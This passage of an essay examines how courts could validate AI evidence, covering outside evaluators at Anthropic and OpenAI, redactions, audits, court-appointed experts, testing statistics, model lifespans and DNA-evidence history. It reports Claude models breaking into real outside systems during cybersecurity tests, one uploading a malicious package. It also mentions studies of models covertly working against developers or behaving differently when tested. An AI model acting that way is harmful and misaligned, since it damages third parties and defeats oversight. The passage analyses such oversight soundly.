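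A government report can be easier to admit as evidence in an American court than other written reports. The hearsay rule generally keeps out a written report unless its author testifies, but Rule 803(8) makes an exception for factual findings from a legally authorised official investigation, unless there is reason to distrust them. In a criminal trial, such findings are admissible under this exception only against the government. If a judge accepted NIST's testing as such an investigation, a defendant could offer its finding that a program often failed, while the prosecution would need a witness to prove that the program worked. The defendant might find it harder to get a NIST scientist to explain the finding, because NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose employees need permission to testify about their official work in other people's lawsuits.

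### METR's access at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has begun working with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders can see the material and publish their conclusions about the risks.

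The fullest account of Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators is in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report. Anthropic has three levels of access. At the lowest, Anthropic decides what the evaluator sees and must approve anything the evaluator publishes. At the second, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Only METR's six-person team has the third level, which also lets it watch how Anthropic trains its models and how the safeguards work.

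METR's terms are much better than those the FBI offered Geisser and Mueller. The FBI wanted the final say over their articles. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and can require redactions only in categories defined beforehand, though it decides what falls into them.

METR had already found weaknesses in Anthropic's risk reporting with less access than this. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since, but thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate.

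In October METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, which covered whether models might act against their developer's intentions. METR had taken on the review before the new terms applied, so Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part, but it removed nothing, according to 春夏冬. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. The conclusion could be right even if the method was unsound, as with the Lifecodes match in *Castro*.

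The private version of a document can also differ from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote in August about how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speedup was "not yet" a factor of two, while in the private version its central estimate was just below two and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold, although the risk of catastrophe was still low.

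### A conclusion without its evidence

METR then made its own estimate of the speed-up. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

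METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just information in the preset categories it had announced in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list important evidence it was unable to discuss.

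A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the unredacted report (White, 2026). She said the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason is serious, especially if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous. But a court could not safely rely on the conclusion alone. An American expert witness may use an inadmissible report if experts in the field would reasonably do so. The opposing lawyer would then want to know how METR reached its figure, and the witness would not know. Kenneth Kidd's testimony about his unpublished DNA data put defence lawyers in much the same position.

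A judge could order Anthropic to disclose the missing evidence under a protective order. Getting it from METR might be harder, because Rule 45 lets a judge cancel a subpoena for trade secrets, or for the work of an expert neither side hired, unless the party asking shows a substantial need.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. On November 16 the company named its first four in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

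- Apollo Research is studying whether models might covertly work against their developers.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is examining the company's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

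Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the access falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also makes clear that its access is not "employee-like".

The following table compares METR's new terms at Anthropic with those of two assessors at OpenAI.

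| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk team; no customer data or privileged legal material, and usually no details of model architecture | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and records | Four months; in the first stage, selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
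| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in preset categories | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing learned from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
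| What the assessor can say about the limits | What access it received, and whether a redaction was justified | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions and refused confirmations affected the conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. It must approve each Transluce staff member involved, and it decides whether to grant their requests for further access. If Transluce disagrees, it can take the dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

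The restriction on what Apollo can publish from staff conversations may be the hardest to work around. An employee might tell Apollo that a team ignored a warning, but Apollo could not publish this if OpenAI declined to confirm it and no document showed it. In a lawsuit, a lawyer could question the same employee under oath.

The right to describe these limits is already useful. In early December, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the study. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI now took the full scope to be "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.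 Other researchers had already said that the programme fell far short of the promise (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

The dispute shows how much independent testing depends on the company's goodwill. A developer that dislikes a study can narrow it, and the evaluator can do little except complain publicly or leave. Evaluators can also depend on the company for funding. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from government or a shared fund, but neither source exists yet, so it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for part of this work.

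Separate agreements also make companies hard to compare. METR tried to avoid this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR reported that redactions removed no important evidence, except where it noted otherwise. This is closer to what the DNA panels did, although each company still had to agree to take part and approve the release of its non-public information.

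### Audits under Illinois law

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will remove some of this choice by requiring large developers of the most advanced models to have independent audits every year from 2028. These developers will not be able to cancel an audit when they expect bad results. The law is the first of its kind in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

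But an auditor needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk of humans losing control of AI, because there are no settled ways to measure this risk and companies do not make standardised claims about it. An auditor could still check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests it had promised and kept the results. Like accrediting a DNA laboratory, this might prevent careless work but would not show whether the system gave the right answer in a particular case.

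Developers who can choose their own auditors may prefer lenient ones, a familiar problem in financial auditing. The most useful part of an audit for a court could be the records behind it, which would exist before anyone knew there would be a lawsuit.

### When the developer reports its own failure

A developer may also publish evidence against itself. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

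In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models in four incidents had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four. The assessment did not cover a separate incident that UK government testers had reported.

Anthropic chose the investigators, gave them the logs and decided what to publish, so this is the least independent kind of test. The company's admission of recklessness is still fairly persuasive, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. The finding that there was no concealment favours the company, so it needs an outside check more than the admission does.

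Similarly, under American evidence law, a party's own statement is not hearsay when an opponent uses it against that party. A company whose systems Claude had entered could therefore quote the finding of recklessness to a jury, but Anthropic could not normally use its own report to prove that there was no concealment. It would have to call someone who had examined the logs, or persuade the judge that it was unfair to quote one finding without the other.

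### Experts whom the court appoints

A judge who does not want to rely on a company's evaluator can appoint a neutral expert. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets the judge ask both sides for nominations or choose someone else who is willing to serve. The expert must report the findings to both sides, and either side can question the expert before trial and cross-examine them in court. Public money pays for the expert in a criminal case. In most civil cases the parties pay, in shares the judge sets.

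The best-known example concerned silicone breast implants. Thousands of women claimed that the implants had caused lupus, scleroderma and other diseases of the immune system or connective tissue. In 1996 Sam Pointer, the Alabama judge preparing the federal cases for trial, appointed a national science panel of four experts, one each in epidemiology, immunology, rheumatology and toxicology. He asked them to review the existing research and say how well it supported the claims. They did not examine the women or run new experiments.

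The panel reported about two years later, at the end of 1998, and found no convincing evidence that the implants caused these diseases. Its members then gave videotaped testimony that lawyers could use in trials around the country. Juries did not have to accept the panel's view, but claims that the implants had caused these diseases became much harder to win. An Institute of Medicine committee reached a similar conclusion in 1999.

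Court appointment did not end arguments about independence. The women's lawyers objected that one panel member had financial dealings with a defendant while serving. Judge Pointer rejected the objection, but the lawyers were at least able to raise it with a judge. Outside court, an evaluator's conflict of interest involving an AI company may become known only if someone chooses to disclose it.

A similar panel could work well for the grouped lawsuits against OpenAI, because many of them raise the same questions about the same model. Those cases are in a California state court, where Rule 706 does not apply, but section 730 of the state's Evidence Code gives judges a similar power. The panel would probably have a harder job than Pointer's, because university researchers had already published large studies of women with implants, while much of the evidence about ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI. The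 judge would have to order the company to provide the original model and its logs, and the experts might have to design the tests themselves.

### Why AI is harder to validate than a DNA test

A DNA laboratory can describe most of the samples it expects by a few features, such as the number of contributors and the amount of DNA from each. People can ask a chatbot almost anything, and a conversation can continue for months, so a test covers only a small part of the possible conversations.

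Even a perfect result may show less than it seems to. If a model gives no dangerous replies in n randomly chosen conversations, the upper 95% limit for its true rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 such conversations, the limit is

3 / 3,000 = 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. If the public has a million conversations with the model every day, up to 1,000 of them could still include a dangerous reply. Lowering the limit to one conversation a day would take three million tests without a failure, and the calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones.

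The testers also need to know the right answer. A forensic scientist who mixes DNA from three people knows whose DNA is in the tube. But suppose two psychologists read the same 1,000 replies from a model to distressed users, and one considers 20 of them dangerous while the other considers 50 dangerous. The failure rate is either 2% or 5%, and testing the model further will not settle which psychologist is right.

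Test results also depend on the set-up. An AI agent combines a model with a harness, software that lets the model use tools and carry out tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at the AI company Hugging Face, said a good harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. She also said repeating a test may require the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which many companies keep secret.

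Experts can disagree even when they have the same test scores. METR's best estimate from one index of test results was that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

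Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Validating a narrow use

Most of these difficulties shrink if a court asks about only one use of a system. Transcribing police interviews, for example, has a fairly clear right answer, so testers can measure a program's mistakes on recordings like the one in the case. They don't need to know what else the underlying model can do.

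Lawyers already do a similar kind of testing when they use software to search for relevant documents. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal magistrate in New York approved a program that would learn from lawyers' choices and then sort about three million emails. The lawyers would check a random sample of the emails it had rejected to see what it had missed, without anyone having to explain every decision the program made.

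Suppose a firm now uses a chatbot for this job. Lawyers first label 2,000 documents and find 400 that are relevant. If the chatbot misses 20 of those, its miss rate is 5%. The result applies to that version of the model with those instructions, on documents of that kind. If the firm changes the model or the instructions, it should repeat the test.

This answer works well for most AI output that a party would offer as evidence, because the party usually has one specific use for it. It helps less in the lawsuits over chatbots, because companies sell them for almost any kind of conversation. Even there, a court could do without an overall grade for ChatGPT and ask how often the model gave dangerous advice in long conversations with suicidal teenagers, and how often it would have done so with a safeguard that OpenAI could have added.

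## Whether court rulings can arrive in time

A company may withdraw a model before a court can answer even a narrow question about it. The lawsuits over ChatGPT concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from the product in February 2026, the same month a California judge grouped the first twelve cases. The judge now in charge did not approve the plaintiffs' lead lawyers until about August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

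### How long the DNA dispute took

The main answers came this long after prosecutors first used DNA evidence in an American court, in 1986:

| Event | Years after first use |
|---|---|
| The judge in *Castro* excludes a match (1989) | 3 |
| First National Research Council panel reports (1992) | 6 |
| Second panel reports (1996) | 10 |
| California's supreme court accepts the product rule in *Soto* (1999) | 13 |

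Lander and Budowle thought the dispute was over after eight years, so how long it lasted depends on whose opinion counts. Appeal courts were slow to react to the critics. Thompson lists ten appeal decisions that had excluded DNA evidence by August 1993, and eight of them came in 1992 or 1993. By then prosecutors had used DNA evidence to win hundreds of convictions.

But laboratories also used the tests for a long time. Lifecodes and Cellmark began selling VNTR tests in 1987, and the FBI did not choose thirteen loci of a newer kind for its national database until 1997. Courts therefore had most of their answers barely in time, while laboratories were still using the tests.

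### How long a model stays in service

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations* list the dates when the companies stop offering each model to software developers. The periods in the table start from the version date in each model's name, which may be slightly earlier than its release.

| Model | Version date | Withdrawal | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 |
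| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (scheduled) | 16 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | June 13, 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 40 |

People who use a chatbot directly can lose access to a model sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. That was four months after the model's release, whereas GPT-4o was available there for 21 months.

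The models also improve quickly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of puzzle environments that people could solve. Leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Expert testimony in March that no AI model could solve such puzzles would have been out of date by November.

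### How long a case takes

The median time from filing to trial in federal civil cases was 33.7 months in the year to June 2026, up from 28.3 months five years earlier, according to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). A lawsuit filed over Claude Opus 4 on the day it was released would, at the 2026 median, have reached trial almost two years after Anthropic withdrew the model.

The wait varies a lot from place to place. U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit* (2026), which also covers the other circuits, gives medians of 18.8 months in eastern Virginia, 29.9 in northern California and 73.3 in eastern California. (The grouped cases against OpenAI are in a state court, which these figures don't cover.)

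These figures do not include the time between the injury and the lawsuit, or any appeal. In *Benavides*, the jury gave its verdict six years and three months after the crash, and Tesla has appealed.

Most civil cases never reach trial. In the year to September 2025, only 1,462 of 355,243 ended at trial, or about 1 in 243, according to U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* (2025). One Florida district accounted for 148,428 of the cases but just nine of the trials. Without that district, the proportion is still about 1 in 142.

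Changing a federal rule is also slow. In November 2024, the evidence committee agreed to draft AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024). In May 2026, Bloomberg Law put the earliest date for Rule 707 more than three years away. Going from that agreement to a finished rule would therefore take at least four and a half years, more than three times as long as GPT-5 will have been available to developers.

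### The argument that courts come too late

These intervals suggest an argument with four premises:

1. A ruling is about one version of a system.
2. A ruling takes years.
3. A version lasts only months.
4. What a court finds out about one version does not carry over to the next.

If all four are true, courts can only make findings about systems that hardly anyone still uses. Even a late verdict can compensate the person who was hurt, so the argument is about whether it helps anyone else.

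Some legal claims concern only one version of a model. The grouped cases arise from GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, and a claim that GPT-4o's design was dangerous depends on how GPT-4o behaved. But a claim about what a company tested, or what it told the public, can cover several years of models. For example, if the state attorneys general win their cases over OpenAI's safety claims, a court order to stop making those claims could apply to its next model too. A judge can also examine several versions in one case, as Fraser did with Horizon.

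A verdict usually takes years, but judges decide important questions before trial. Seven months after Sewell Setzer's mother sued over his death, Judge Conway allowed product liability claims about a chatbot app to go forward.

Criminal cases are faster. The median federal felony case took 7.4 months from filing to its end, according to U.S. Courts, well within the life of every model in the table. But most defendants plead guilty, and almost half of new criminal cases concern immigration and tend to end quickly. A serious challenge to a complicated program takes much longer. In *Caneiro*, the judge ruled on STRmix three years after the defence challenged it.

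The newer models in the table were available for a little over a year, but developers could use the June 2023 version of GPT-4 for longer than the median civil case takes to reach trial. A police department may use the same facial recognition program for years, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it.

A company can withdraw a model without deleting it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). OpenAI may let some developers pay for continued access after a shutdown. American courts also expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, and can punish a company that doesn't.

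Having the weights may not be enough to reproduce what a model did. Anyone who reopens an old GPT-4o conversation in ChatGPT now gets a newer model. Since October 2026, the latest version of Anthropic's programming interface has lacked the settings that control how random a model's answers are, so an expert who used them in a test would need an older version to repeat it. The safest course is for a judge to order the company, at the start of the case, to keep the model and its instructions, safety filters and settings.

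### What carried over when the DNA tests changed

The DNA dispute provides the best objection to the last premise, that findings do not carry over. As the dispute was ending, laboratories replaced VNTRs with short tandem repeats, or STRs. Like VNTRs, STRs vary between people in the number of repeats, but each repeat is usually only four DNA letters long. The whole stretch is therefore short enough to copy by PCR even when the DNA has badly decayed.

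An analyst can also count the repeats exactly. A person might have 12 repeats on one chromosome and 14 on the other, where a VNTR test would have given two approximate lengths. The experts in *Castro* and *Yee* had argued over match windows and bins, but exact counts left little to dispute about either. Much of what those courts had learned about reading bands on a film soon became useless.

The population genetics, though, was as useful as before. Suppose that at one STR locus 10% of alleles have 12 repeats and 20% have 14. The frequency of people with both is

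2pq = 2 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.04.

A single STR locus usually varies less than a VNTR locus, so laboratories test more of them. If the genotype at each of the FBI's thirteen original loci had a frequency of 0.04, the profile's frequency would be 0.04¹³, or about 1 in 1.5 quintillion. The theta correction works as before, so setting theta at 0.01 raises the frequency at each locus to 0.044 and makes the whole profile about three and a half times as common. *Soto* was about VNTRs, which laboratories were already phasing out, but its reasoning about the product rule was just as relevant to STRs.

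The population genetics still applied after laboratories bought new equipment because it was about people. An error rate for an AI model is more like a match window, which depended on the equipment. A developer can change the training data or the safeguards, so the old model's error rate may not apply to the new one.

### What could carry over for AI

Some findings in AI cases are also about people. If a court hears good evidence that drivers stop watching the road when a car steers itself, or that teenagers come to trust a chatbot more after months of conversation, that evidence is relevant to the next car or chatbot too.

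Legal duties carry over to new models even more easily, because they need not mention a particular model. A court could hold that a developer must test for foreseeable dangers, keep the results and the version it tested, and give them to the other side in a lawsuit. In *Yee*, the magistrate relied on a 1970 computer case that was older than forensic DNA testing. Lawyers can also reuse a legal theory for a new kind of product. According to Bernard and Hendrix, many of the attorneys general's claims against OpenAI resemble those that states had just settled with Meta over social media.

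The most basic question in the ChatGPT cases is whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still finding this out on December 1, 2026. If a court decides that the law can, the decision will matter for models that don't exist yet.

However, if courts require a particular test, the duty is clear but may soon be obsolete, like the rule about bins in *Porter*. A duty to test "adequately" will last, but it gives a developer little guidance. Courts could avoid both problems by requiring a developer to show that its tests resembled the system's real use, and leaving the choice of test to experts.

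Better testing practices can also spread slowly. Thompson quotes a 1991 prediction by Michael Saks and Jonathan Koehler that the most important legacy of the DNA debate would be stricter testing in the other forensic sciences. In 2009, the National Academies found that most of those sciences still lacked it.

### Stopping harm before the trial

A court does not always have to wait for a trial to stop something dangerous. It can issue a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court said that the party asking for one must show four things:

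- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships is in its favour;
- the order is in the public interest.

In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. An order issued without notice to the other side normally expires within 14 days.

In a 1986 case about medical supplies, Judge Richard Posner expressed the decision as a formula. If P is the chance that the person asking is right, the judge should grant the injunction when

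P × (harm from wrongly refusing) > (1 − P) × (harm from wrongly granting).

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a chatbot is dangerous, but wrongly leaving it alone would do five times as much harm as wrongly restricting it. Then 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is greater than 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the formula favours an injunction. The *Winter* test is stricter because it requires the party seeking the injunction to be likely to win, and a 30% chance is too low.

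Someone seeking an injunction also needs evidence early, usually before the company has handed over its records. A person who has already been hurt may not be entitled to an injunction in federal court. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a man during a traffic stop, and the Supreme Court held that he could not seek an order against chokeholds without showing that they were likely to choke him again. The parents of a teenager who has died could face the same objection. State attorneys general are better placed because they can often seek orders protecting the public.

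The order must also be specific. An order to "make ChatGPT safe" would be too vague to enforce, and an order about GPT-4o would have done little once OpenAI moved its users to another model. A judge could instead order the company to interrupt any conversation that its own software flags for self-harm with high confidence. OpenAI might object that this would restrict speech or cut off people who were getting help, and the judge would have to consider both objections with little evidence.

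Admissibility hearings are another early remedy, and the slow pace is less of a problem there. If a prosecutor wants to use AI output but cannot show that it is reliable, the judge can exclude it without finding out how good the system is. Delay still hurts a defendant who is in jail until the hearing, as the defendants in *Yee* were for nearly a year.

### Whether the fear of a verdict is enough

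A verdict that comes years late can affect what a company does today, if the company sees it coming. Suppose that a safeguard would cost $8 million and prevent one death. Without it, the family would have a one-in-four chance of winning $43 million, about what Tesla owes in compensation in *Benavides*. The expected cost of leaving the safeguard out is

0.25 × $43 million = $10.75 million,

so a company that cared only about money would still pay for the safeguard.

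If the company pays the family six years later and could earn 10% a year on the money meanwhile, the expected cost in today's money falls to about $6.1 million, and the safeguard no longer looks worthwhile. Punitive damages can offset this drop. With the full $243 million from *Benavides*, the expected cost is about $34 million even after the delay. Courts may also add interest to an award.

Deterrence therefore only partly answers the argument that courts rule too late. It requires the company to have some idea of what a court will expect, and the first cases about a new technology offer little guidance. There is also not much direct evidence that lawsuits have made AI models safer. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT six months after the Raines sued, but it regularly retires old models, so the timing is weak evidence that the lawsuit led to the removal.

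Liability deters the largest harms least. A company with $100 billion cannot pay more than that, whether it causes $200 billion of damage or $2 trillion, so liability gives it no further reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay. Compensation also cannot bring back the dead or return the years someone spent in prison because of a false match. Relying on a trial afterwards makes little sense for a disaster that might kill thousands of people. Governments can require tests or audits before release, as they do with new drugs, and leave courts to enforce those requirements.

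### The danger of ruling too early

A fast ruling can also be wrong, and the mistake may outlast the AI system that the court ruled on. Florida's ruling in *Andrews* came only about two years after DNA evidence first reached court. Other courts cited it, although no defence expert had testified. In a 1989 article that Thompson quotes, Lander wrote that judges had been "too hasty" because scientists had not yet agreed on standards for the forensic tests. A court that had waited until 1992 would have known much more.

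AI could make this problem worse. According to the argument from delay, findings about one version do not apply to the next, but a busy judge may apply them anyway. If one court accepts a facial recognition program at a hearing where nobody objects, prosecutors will cite the decision for later versions, and perhaps for other companies' programs. Courts could then accept an untested version because of a favourable finding about an older one.

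A written rule can also become outdated. According to Furman, one objection to making Rule 707 always require an expert was that AI might someday be able to validate itself. That seems a poor reason to do without experts now, but it supports the redraft's exception for other kinds of proof.

Courts must decide the cases in front of them, even when the reliability of the evidence is unsettled. If a judge puts off that question and admits the evidence, the defendant bears the risk that it is unreliable. It is better to keep unproven evidence out and rule narrowly on the rest. The judge can record which version of the system the party used, for what purpose, what test results supported it, and whether the other side had an expert. When a new version arrives, the party can repeat the same tests and show the court any differences. If the results are similar and the use is the same, the second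 hearing may take only an afternoon.
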